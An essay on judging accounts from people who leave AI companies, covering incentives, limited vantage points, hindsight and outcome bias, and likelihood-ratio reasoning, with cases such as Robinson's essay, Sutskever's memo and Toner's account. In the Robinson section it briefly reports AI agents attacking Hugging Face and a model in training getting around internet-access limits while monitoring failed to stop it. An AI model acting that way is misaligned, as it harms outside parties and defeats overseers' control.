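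Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, studied lawsuits under this act and found that as the financial incentives to report grew, so did the number of lawsuits, the share that the government joined and the share that ended in a settlement. The government also spent longer investigating, as one would expect if fewer of the cases were obviously worthless. If money mainly attracted greedy people with weak cases, the share of good lawsuits should have fallen. Companies sometimes settle weak cases to avoid the cost of a trial, so the government's decision to join is the better measure of quality.

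An earlier study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), points the same way. It examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where rewards are often available because the government is a major customer, compared with 14% in other industries. The study found no sign that the rewards had led to more frivolous lawsuits. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so money may not explain the whole gap, but the findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that rewards mostly produce false accusations.

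These results apply only partly to people who leave AI companies. A whistleblower under the False Claims Act is paid only if the government recovers money, has to persuade a lawyer and then investigators, and usually accuses the company of something it has already done. A former employee who writes a newspaper essay about the future of AI gets attention before anyone has checked the claims, and keeps most of it even if the prediction fails years later.

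The studies therefore suggest that asking whether a speaker would still gain if they turned out to be wrong is more useful than asking whether they gain from being believed. Ho's company will struggle if AI companies don't need the data he thinks they need, so he has a commercial reason to get that judgement right. A commentator who lives on speaking fees has much less to lose from a bad forecast.

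## Work out what the person could see

A speaker with no grudge and nothing to gain can still be wrong about things they never saw. The leading AI companies employ thousands of people and limit what each can find out, so a reader needs to know which part of the company a speaker is describing.

### How AI companies limit what staff know

*Compartmentalization* means limiting information inside a company to those who need it for their work. While OpenAI was developing o1, its first reasoning model, only vetted staff could discuss the project, and only in some parts of the office, according to Ferra.ru's *OpenAI усилила меры безопасности на фоне угроз шпионажа*. An engineer on another product could honestly have said he had heard of no safety problems with o1, even if there were some, because nobody was allowed to tell him about it.

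Dario Amodei described a similar rule at Anthropic in a 2023 podcast interview. The company told staff about a technical improvement only if they needed to know, so that very few people could leak all of its secrets, even if many could leak one.

Both companies are especially protective of their models' architectures, or internal designs. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* story in the *Hindustan Times*, reports that OpenAI suspected Korbak, Wang and Balesni of leaking information about these designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages. OpenAI fired all three a week later. They say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They also say they had warned colleagues that new architectures could make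 AI systems harder to understand and control. Presumably few other employees know enough about the designs to confirm or reject that warning.

Outside inspectors face limits too. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, but Anthropic can redact some architectural details from what they publish. At OpenAI, assessors' access to source code, training data and saved versions of models depends on "what each evaluation needs", according to a company statement quoted by thezvi. What an inspector with "employee-level access" can see therefore depends on which employees' access they are given.

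Less is known about internal access at Google DeepMind. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had begun holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. The delay limits what outsiders learn, but it doesn't show how much one DeepMind team knows about another.

These rules can be looser in practice than they sound. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects. Some research documents were also available on GitHub and Slack, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository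 doesn't contain model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves (UA.News, *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*). The engineer whom US authorities charged over the hidden recording device had allegedly used an internal AI tool to look up executives' trips to Saudi Arabia, which had little to do with his job.

An employee might have been able to read another team's code but not to learn that a secret project existed. The departure date also matters. OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026, and people who leave after that may know less about other teams than people who left in 2023.

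### Questions that fix a vantage point

| Question | What the answer tells a reader |
|---|---|
| What was the person's role? | Which decisions they made, advised on or only heard about |
| Which team were they on? | Whose daily work they saw |
| When did they join, move and leave? | Which events they could have witnessed |
| Which documents did they write or read? | Whether they know a test result from the original or from a colleague's summary |
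| Which meetings did they attend? | Whether they heard the reasons for a decision or only its outcome |

Readers can answer some of these questions from career profiles and the lists of contributors on research papers. News reports are less reliable, and some got Mrinank Sharma's job title wrong when he left Anthropic. Departing employees can usually give their role and dates without breaking a confidentiality agreement, but they may not be free to list the documents they read. It is also worth asking what they looked at, because they may never have opened some of the files they had access to.

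A disagreement over computing power at OpenAI shows why a person's position in a company matters. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that researchers working on anything other than language models often received too little or nothing. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that long-term, foundational research still got most of the company's compute. The researchers knew about their own refused requests, while Chen could see the total. Both accounts could be right, particularly if much of what Chen counts as foundational research is about language models.

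### What one witness can establish

One witness can establish that something happened. An engineer who watched a manager cancel a safety test knows that it happened at least once, however little else the engineer saw. But one witness can rarely establish that something never happens, or that it happens everywhere, because those claims also cover teams the witness didn't know.

Suppose that 10% of a company's teams shorten their safety tests before a launch, and a departing employee knew five teams well. Each of those teams has a 0.9 chance of not doing this, so the chance that even an honest and observant employee would leave without having seen the practice is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

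| Share of teams with the practice | Chance of missing it after knowing 2 teams | 5 teams | 12 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 28% |
| 30% | 49% | 17% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 3% | under 0.1% |

"I never saw anything like that" is therefore decent evidence against a practice that half the company follows, but poor evidence against a rare one. Even if 45% of teams shortened their tests, someone who knew five teams would have a 5% chance of knowing none that did.

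It is just as hard to generalise from what the employee did see. If they saw the practice in one of five teams, the 95% confidence interval for the share of teams that follow it runs from under 1% to about 70%.

These figures hold only if the five teams are a random draw from a large company and the employee would notice the practice in any of them that had it. Neither is likely to be quite true. People mostly know the teams next to their own, which often share a manager and the same habits. If every team in one division out of ten has the practice, no other team does, and all five teams belong to the same division, the chance of missing it rises from 59% to 90%. It rises to 77% if the teams are random but the employee would notice the practice only half the time. If the practice exists only in secret projects, people outside them will almost always miss it. But an internal auditor whose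 job is to look for shortened tests would miss them less often than the table shows.

Accounts from different parts of a company help a great deal. If five people each knew five teams, with no overlap, they would have covered 25 teams, and the chance that all five had missed a practice found in 10% of teams would be only 7%. If the five were friends from one team, the other four would add almost nothing to what the first said.

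The same limits apply to companies. After the three firings, OpenAI's research leaders wrote, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns" (quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). To be sure of that, they would have to know the real reason for every dismissal in the company's history, including those decided by managers elsewhere in the company. They could speak with much more authority about the three cases they had investigated.

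### David Robinson's essay on OpenAI

Robinson worked at OpenAI for more than three years before *The Atlantic* published his essay on 3 October 2026. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* reports that he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. Financial Express says only that he helped draft the framework. The difference would matter if he explained the choices made in the framework, because its lead author would probably know which proposals colleagues had rejected and a contributor might not.

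Someone in his job would normally see test results before the public did, requests to change a report's wording, and the number of days between the last test and the release. So he is well placed to say that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next". We hardly need the random-draw assumption for him. By his own description in Mint, he led the writing of the reports published with each major launch, so he saw nearly all of those launches rather than a sample.

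But his position limited what he could see. Someone whose report is due on launch day meets other teams when they are most rushed. All 12 of his reports were also for models that OpenAI released, and he might never have seen a launch that the company abandoned. In the week of his essay, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). That decision is a point in the company's favour, and a count of launches would leave it out.

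Robinson's main claims are about culture. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". This is close to how the company describes its own strategy of iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as problems appear, so it doesn't take an insider to confirm it. His disputed claim is that the time for this approach has passed, which depends on how bad the next error could be. For that he relied partly on Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board and had warned of an irreversible loss of control. Christiano's own argument is the better source for that claim, since Robinson's years at OpenAI don't make it any stronger.

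His statement that the company's safety work starts from "unimpeded optimism" is harder to test. Working on 12 launches would have given him plenty of chances to observe this attitude in the people he worked with. But OpenAI had about 10,000 people on LinkedIn by July 2026, and he could not observe it in research teams he never dealt with. The claim is best read as a first-hand description of how OpenAI prepares its launches.

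The incidents Robinson cited were already public. OpenAI itself had reported that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and that a model in training later got around limits on its internet access. In the second case the monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, as it should have. Anthropic had also admitted that it once disabled some safeguards by mistake. A reader who distrusts Robinson can rely on the companies' own accounts of all this. He adds the explanation that such incidents are "typical of the industry, given the speed and flexibility with which people operate". He knew how people operated at OpenAI. The Anthropic case is some evidence that his explanation applies to the rest of the industry, but he had no inside view of other companies.

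Robinson also said that he had met no colleague with experience in nuclear or aviation safety. Readers can easily mistake this for a claim that OpenAI employed no such people. Suppose he knew the backgrounds of 300 colleagues out of 10,000, or 3%. If 20 specialists from those industries were scattered at random through the company, the chance that none of them would be among those 300 is 0.97^20, or about 54%. With 100 specialists, it would be about 5%. So his remark makes it unlikely that OpenAI had hired many such people, but it doesn't rule out a few.

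That calculation is unfair to him in one respect. A company that hired a nuclear safety engineer for her expertise would probably assign her to safety work, where Robinson was likely to meet her. His remark is therefore stronger evidence about the safety teams than about the whole company. OpenAI could refute the broader reading by naming one such employee from his time there. It may also have consulted outside experts whom he never met.

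OpenAI didn't address the remark in its reply. According to Constantin, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. The company also said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The shelved launch supports that claim and is a fair answer to anyone who concludes from the essay that OpenAI never slows down. But the new measures are mostly plans to fix the weaknesses that Robinson described, and they don't show whether he was right about the culture in which those weaknesses arose.

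### Ilya Sutskever's memo about Sam Altman

Senior people see more than junior ones, but they also hear more from others, and they can lose track of what they saw and what they were told. In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. The board fired Altman that November and reinstated him within days.

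Lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath about the memo in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that most or all of its screenshots had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Some of its claims also came from her, including that Altman had been pushed out of his previous job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had not verified this because he fully believed what she told him. But Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, had written in 2024 that the firm told Altman it should find someone else to run it if he was going to work full-time on OpenAI, and that Altman agreed. Graham was Altman's friend, but he was much closer to the event than Sutskever.

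Sutskever conceded in his testimony that he had once thought he knew things he had only heard, and said he had learned how much first-hand knowledge matters in such cases. A director who read the memo in 2023 might have trusted every page as the first-hand account of a chief scientist who had worked with Altman for years, although much of it came from Murati.

The memo still has some value as evidence. Murati worked directly with Altman and could describe her own dealings with him. Screenshots show what people wrote no matter who passed them on, although someone had to choose which ones to include. But it would be a mistake to count Sutskever and Murati as two independent witnesses to the same events. Both also signed the staff letter that demanded Altman's return, so neither can have held a simple view of what the evidence called for.

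Other parts of the case against Altman didn't depend on her. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an article in *The Atlantic* that draws on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. By its account, the directors had already discovered that Altman had not been forthcoming with them about several matters, including a breach of the rules of the board that reviewed new releases for safety. Sutskever also told three of them that he didn't think Altman was the person who "should have the finger on the button for AGI", a judgement he could base on his own years with Altman.

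The law firm WilmerHale later had a wider view than any of these people, because it interviewed dozens of them and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had found a breakdown in trust but no conduct that required Altman's removal. The company didn't publish the full report, so outsiders can't see how WilmerHale treated the claims that Sutskever had only heard from Murati.

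### Facebook's reply to Frances Haugen

Companies sometimes dismiss a person's whole account because that person saw only a small part of the company. Frances Haugen worked on civic misinformation as a product manager at Facebook from 2019 to 2021. She copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, which became the basis of a *Wall Street Journal* series, and testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 5 October 2021.

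Facebook responded the same day that she had worked there for less than two years, had no direct reports and "never attended a decision-point meeting with C-level executives". It added that she had testified more than six times that she didn't work on the subject in question. During the hearing, a spokesman had pointed out on Twitter that she hadn't worked on child safety or Instagram.

These were fair questions about what she could see, and Haugen herself had told the senators what she hadn't worked on. But Facebook's answer did little to weaken claims that rested on the documents, because her rank had no bearing on what the company's own researchers had found. Those researchers did work on Instagram, and one of their internal slides read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls".

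Others who examined the company also found support for the documents. The documents described a programme called cross-check, which exempted many prominent users from Facebook's normal rule enforcement. Later that month, Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, said Facebook had not been fully forthcoming with it about the programme.

The slide did need context that its headline left out. Facebook pointed out that the figure covered only girls who said they had body image issues. It also said that, for 11 of the 12 problems in the study, teenage girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to think Instagram made it better than worse. Haugen had chosen what to copy, and a specialist on the Instagram team might have chosen differently or explained the figures more carefully.

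Her lack of seniority most weakened her claim that Facebook's leaders knowingly put profit before safety. Research reports can show that staff had identified a harm, and sometimes that they had proposed a remedy, but they seldom show why an executive rejected it. The reason might have been money, weak evidence or other problems the remedy would have caused. Someone who was present for those decisions could have said more about the reasons. Facebook could also have released its records of the decisions, which would have been a better answer to her claim than describing her job.

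Departing AI staff rarely bring documents with them, so readers usually have to rely more on what the person was in a position to see than the senators did with Haugen. She could collect so many documents because Facebook's internal network let most employees read discussions far outside their own teams. Within days of her testimony, Facebook restricted access to some of its internal groups on platform safety and elections.

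## Check for hindsight in the telling

Frances Haugen's documents had dates on them, but most people who leave AI companies write from memory, often after something has gone wrong. David Robinson's essay, for example, came out after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to remember an outcome as more foreseeable than it was. It can lead an honest speaker to overstate how clearly they saw trouble coming, and lead readers to be too hard on the people who missed it.

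### Fischhoff's experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word description of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes, using only the passage. Some read just the description. For the others, Fischhoff added a sentence saying that one of the four outcomes had happened, which was false for most of them.

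| Outcome of the war | Average estimate with no ending | Average estimate after reading that this happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like these, using four events and several groups of students. The estimate rose in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Learning that something had happened about doubled the odds people gave it.

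He then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high, which was not significantly better. Another group guessed what students who didn't know the ending had said, and overshot by 8.7 points. So people who know how a story ends overestimate both what they would have foreseen and what others could have foreseen.

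The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British had won rated its importance at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for students who saw no ending and 4.1 for those who read that the Gurkhas had won. This may matter more than the probabilities to someone judging a leaver's account. After an accident, an engineer may sincerely remember a colleague's offhand remark as a warning and leave out ten reassuring remarks from the same month.

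A study by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth comes closest to the position of someone writing about a former employer. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their predictions. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. If an employee once saw a 15% chance of a serious security failure, and believing it had happened doubled the odds she remembered, she would recall thinking the chance was about 26%.

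People can also learn from an outcome. Fischhoff's example is a judge who has seen four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If they win the fifth war, the judge should raise the estimate of their chance of winning from 50% to 60%. An employee who sees a model escape its test environment likewise learns something about the environment, but would be mistaken to think they already knew it.

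Later research supports the effect but suggests it is modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which means a typical person who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who didn't. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found a correlation of 0.17, an effect of nearly the same size. Both reviews found larger effects for almanac questions, which test general knowledge, and the 2004 review found smaller ones for real events and case histories.

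Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt with 890 participants and two that found no significant effect. The general finding rests on 95 studies, so the two failures are a better reason to doubt the size of the effect than its existence.

Guilbault and colleagues also found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. Asking a speaker to be careful about hindsight, or trying to allow for it as a reader, will therefore probably not help much, so a record from the time is more useful.

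### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Hindsight bias concerns what people could have foreseen. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result, even when the result depended on luck. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to students and told them how each had turned out. In one case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to +30, the students rated his decision at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, although the bet was the same. The first of these experiments had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 people online and found the same bias.

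The students knew everything the decision-maker had known, so the result should have made no difference to them. People outside an AI company know much less. For them, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision, because careless companies presumably have more accidents, but the evidence is weak if careful companies have accidents too.

A good result is just as easy to misread. If a company takes a 5% risk of a serious incident with each launch, it has about a 77% chance of getting through five launches without one (0.95^5). If it does, someone who left in protest after the first launch will look like an alarmist, even if they judged the risk correctly. Readers who dismiss a warning because nothing has happened yet make the same mistake as those who believe every warning after an accident, because both judge the warning by the outcome.

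### How reasons for leaving change with time

Companies often hold exit interviews, in which a manager or someone from human resources asks departing employees why they are leaving. In *A Study of Exit Interviews* (1985), Joseph Zarandona and Michael Camuso compared the answers people gave when they left with those they gave 18 months later. Gary Dessler's textbook *Human Resource Management* reports the figures.

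| Reason given | On leaving | 18 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and benefits | 38% | 12% |
| Supervision | 4% | 24% |

König, Richter and Isak, in *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees' complaints*, describe a 1969 comparison by Lefkowitz and Katz, which found that the reasons people gave in exit interviews only weakly matched those they gave in a later questionnaire. In the interviews, people had apparently held back and given more socially acceptable reasons. Giacalone (1988), in *Discussion Willingness in the Exit Interview*, cites a 1971 study by Hinrichs that found no significant correlation between the two sets of answers.

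The later answer is likely to be franker. For *Exit Interviews*, Johns spoke to ten people leaving a publishing company in Sydney. One wanted a reference from his manager, another thought she might come back, and all worried about how their comments could affect colleagues who were staying. Johns worked in the company's human resources department, so they may have held back with her too. Most of these worries fade after a year and a half, when the person has settled into another job and many old colleagues have left.

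But the later answer is also more of a reconstruction. Someone who left for more money and has grown used to it may now remember the bad manager more vividly than the old salary. They have probably told the story many times and heard what other former colleagues thought. They may also have learned things about the manager after they resigned, which can't have been their reasons for leaving. We can't tell from the figures in the table whether the later answers reflect frankness or reconstruction, because Zarandona and Camuso had no independent record of why anyone left. A complaint about the manager made before the resignation would be evidence of frankness.

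How a company handles a departure may also affect what the person says about it later. König and colleagues surveyed 164 Germans who had resigned from a job. Those who had an exit interview reported complaining less about their old employer, apparently because they felt it had treated them more fairly. This is a correlation, and people who resign on good terms may be more likely to get an exit interview. Still, it is a reason to ask how someone left before comparing what they said then with what they say now.

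A farewell post by an AI researcher resembles an exit interview with a much larger audience. *The Use of Exit Interviews in the U.S Lodging Industry* (Deale, Stalcup and colleagues, 2008) cites a finding that people report their reasons more accurately when the employer keeps the answers confidential and combines them with other people's. A post under the researcher's own name, which the old employer and every future employer can read, has neither protection. Someone who posts a warm farewell and then criticizes the employer harshly a year later may have been polite at first or may have changed their mind, and neither is dishonest. Zarkesh says openly that he changed his mind, so readers know not to treat his present opinion of Anthropic as the one he held as an employee.

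### Helen Toner's account of Sam Altman's removal

Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, was a director of OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, not an employee. She was one of the four board members who voted to remove Altman. Her account is a good case for comparing earlier and later versions, because she and the company both made public statements at the time and again six months later.

On 17 November 2023 the board announced, without giving examples, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and that this had hindered its work. The next day OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices, and called it a breakdown in communication. When Toner resigned from the board later that month, she wrote on X that the decision had been about the board's ability to supervise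 the company, and that the directors had not been trying to slow OpenAI's work.

In May 2024 Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and in some cases had lied to it. According to her, the directors learned about ChatGPT's release on Twitter, Altman hadn't told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that after she published a paper that displeased him, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

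The central charge, that Altman was not honest with the board, is the same in both versions, so Toner didn't invent it after the removal failed. Before the board acted, Ilya Sutskever's memo had already accused Altman of lying, although much of the memo's material came from Mira Murati. Toner mostly added examples. Their absence in November is weak evidence of hindsight, because a board in a legal and public crisis has good reason to say little.

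A reader still needs to check when she learned that Altman owned the fund. Journalists reported his ownership in February 2024, so a reader could suspect that she added it to her reasons afterwards. Keach Hagey's book about Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), reports that the directors found out in 2023, before they removed him. Hagey's sources may include the directors, so a board email from the summer of 2023 would be better evidence.

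Hindsight matters most for the ChatGPT example. By May 2024 ChatGPT was so successful that launching it without telling the board seemed astonishing. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, and another new director, Larry Summers, replied in *The Economist* that the company had released it as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That is a fair point about how important the launch looked in November 2022, but it doesn't contradict Toner's claim that nobody told the board. She could be right about what happened and still, like her listeners, overestimate how serious it seemed at the time.

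Taylor also told the podcast he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He said WilmerHale's review had found that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner had said much the same in November 2023. Her complaint in May, that Altman had misinformed the board about safety processes, was about honesty even though it involved safety. Taylor and Summers added that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. Those six months began after his return, when he knew the last board had removed him for a lack of candour, so they are poor evidence of how he treated that board.

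The lesson Toner drew changed the most. Two days before the podcast came out, she and Tasha McCauley, another former director, argued in *The Economist* that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. They cited the recent departures of safety staff as a bad sign for OpenAI. Jan Leike had resigned less than two weeks earlier, and readers could easily have concluded that the board had foreseen such departures in November. The departures may support the argument for regulation, but they couldn't have been a reason for removing Altman.

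Outcome bias works against Toner. The removal collapsed within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and many people concluded that the directors had been foolish. WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company, though perhaps they should have. But their failure to predict the revolt doesn't affect whether Altman misled them. Minutes and emails from 2022 and 2023 would be much better evidence on that question than the outcome.

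### Reading the Challenger record in order

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

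A presidential commission soon found that engineers had known about problems with the joint for years. Most people remember a version in which managers under pressure to keep to a schedule ignored clear warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan held roughly this view when she began her research for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), and she expected to find that managers had knowingly broken safety rules.

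Vaughan then read the internal record in chronological order, and it looked different. NASA had formally waived a safety requirement before several flights. She had at first taken this for a violation, but NASA's rules provided for such waivers. When the O-rings came back damaged from a flight, engineers investigated, concluded that the damage was within a safe margin, and recommended flying again. Several flights without damage often followed. When damage recurred, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to treat a departure from its original standard as normal.

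The link with cold weather was also much less obvious than it became later. The most gas had leaked past the seals on the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F, but some had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. Anyone who knows how the shuttle was lost will pick out the cold launch at once. The people on the call had to consider both launches, and the engineers could not prove that temperature explained the difference.

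Vaughan's critics think she excused too much. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied industrial accidents, argued that she blamed culture when managers had simply used their power to overrule their engineers. The record of the evening before the launch supports him. The engineers testified that a senior Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and that the company then reversed its advice while two engineers were still objecting. Vaughan's reading is more convincing for the years before that evening's call, when the engineers themselves kept recommending flights, than for the call itself.

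One of the two, Roger Boisjoly, had also written a memo to Thiokol's head of engineering in July 1985, warning that the company could lose a flight and its crew if it didn't give priority to fixing the joint. Hindsight can't explain that memo, because he named the part that failed and described the result six months before the accident. The memo would be weaker evidence if he had sent similar ones about dozens of other parts, because the shuttle had hundreds of parts whose failure could have destroyed it.

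Outcome bias had also affected judgments before the accident. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which made the joint look safe. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reported that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Even if the engineers were right, the first 24 flights had a 79% chance of all succeeding.

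### The dated-record test

A dated record can show that a concern came before a quarrel. It can also show whether a speaker foresaw a problem, if the speaker wrote it before anyone knew the outcome. The record can be a public forecast, a memo or a message to a colleague. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo on OpenAI's security is the sort of document to look for, though outsiders have only his description of its wording. If the speaker can't share a document, a colleague who received the warning can sometimes confirm it, provided the colleague remembers when it came and what it said. "We were all worried" isn't enough, because hindsight can distort the colleague's memory too.

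How specific a warning was matters as well as its date. Suppose ten kinds of serious incident could happen at an AI company, each with an independent 20% chance in a given year. The chance of at least one is about 89%, so someone who warned only that something would go wrong would probably be right even if they knew nothing about the company. A warning about one particular kind would come true by luck only 20% of the time. A later incident should therefore count in a speaker's favour only if they predicted that kind of incident.

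In May 2024, Leike posted that OpenAI should put much more effort into security, monitoring, preparedness, adversarial robustness, alignment, confidentiality and the effects of AI on society, among other things. Two years later, the Hugging Face attack and the subsequent failure of OpenAI's monitoring both fit his list, but the list is so broad that almost any incident would have fitted it. The attack adds a little support to his general view that OpenAI was underinvesting in safety, but none to his specific complaint about computing power.

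Zoë Hitzig's forecast that OpenAI's later ads would break its promises is easier to test. If the company is still keeping all those promises after several years of heavy advertising, that should count against her forecast. The Hugging Face attack has no bearing on it, because she made no prediction about rogue agents.

The test applies to claims about foresight. Robinson could have noticed the short gap between the last safety test and a launch whether or not an accident followed, and a launch calendar would show whether he was right. An accident could still have changed which launches he remembered, so it is better to check all 12 launches than only the ones he mentions.

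## Decide how far to believe and what to do

Suppose a former employee says that her company cut a safety test short before a launch. She worked on the test, left on poor terms, and has no record from the time. A reader who knows all this still has to decide how likely the claim is to be true, and whether that is likely enough to act on.

### Turning the checks into a number

The *likelihood ratio* of an account is how many times more probable the account is if its claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the odds after hearing the account.

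Suppose a reader starts by giving the claim a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that this leaver would have a 30% chance of publicly saying the test was cut short if it was, and a 10% chance if it wasn't. The first chance is three times the second, so the odds triple to 3 to 4, and the probability rises to about 43%. These inputs and those in the later examples are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often departing AI staff make true or false claims.

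| The account comes from | Chance of it if the claim is true | Chance of it if the claim is false | Ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leaver who worked on the test | 30% | 10% | 3 | 43% |
| The same leaver, with a serious grievance | 40% | 20% | 2 | 33% |
| The same leaver, with a memo from before any quarrel | 30% | 3% | 10 | 71% |
| Someone who would have said it either way | 30% | 30% | 1 | 20% |

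A grievance raises both chances, because an angry person is more likely to report real misconduct and also more likely to imagine it. It therefore lowers the ratio less than readers tend to assume. The last row fits a liar, but it also fits a sincere person who never saw the test and believes that all AI companies cut corners.

The chance of hearing a false claim includes both lying and honest error. If the 10% is 4% lying and 6% error, complete proof of her sincerity would raise the ratio from 3 to 5 and belief to 56%. Even a very large sacrifice couldn't raise either further.

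Readers can easily count one fact several times. A reader who trusts an account less because the company fired the speaker, then less again because she is angry, and then even less because her tone is harsh has probably counted the dismissal three times.

The reader's starting belief matters too. With a ratio of 3, someone who began at 5% ends at 14%, and someone who began at 50% ends at 75%. These two readers agree about the speaker but started with different views of AI companies, so they should be arguing about the companies' records.

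### Former teammates are not independent witnesses

Three independent accounts with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 27, which raises a probability of 20% to about 87%. Accounts are independent if a mistake in one doesn't make the same mistake more likely in the others. People from one team rarely give independent accounts, because they sat through the same briefings, discussed the same worries, and may have read drafts of one another's posts. If one of them misunderstood why the test stopped early, the others probably did too.

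Statisticians have a formula for how many independent measurements a set of correlated ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of accounts and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent accounts to 1 for copies. Eight accounts with ρ = 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent accounts (8 / 4.5). Raising 3 to the power of 1.8 gives a combined ratio of about 7, so belief rises from 20% to 64%. Eight independent accounts would raise it above 99.9%. The result is only a rough guide, because the formula suits measurements with a bell-shaped spread of errors much better than it suits human testimony.

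More accounts from the same team would barely raise belief. At ρ = 0.5, the effective number of accounts stays below 2 however many teammates speak, so belief can't pass 69%. A ninth account from that team would add less than one percentage point to the 64%, while one from an unconnected team would raise belief to 84%.

How independent the accounts are depends on the claim. If eight people each watched a manager cancel a different test, their accounts are nearly independent evidence that cancellations happened. Their opinions on whether the company is reckless are much less independent, because they have probably debated that question for months. Small disagreements are a sign of independence. One of the six people who told Kahn about the shortage of computing power at OpenAI disputed when it began, so at least that source wasn't repeating an agreed story. Ten press articles about one resignation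 letter should count as one account.

### What Mrinank Sharma wrote and what the headlines made of it

Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 is a useful test of whether people give a departure too much weight, because anyone can compare the coverage with his full letter. He posted the letter on X and republished it later that week on Substack, under the name mrinank, in a post titled *Why I Left Anthropic*.

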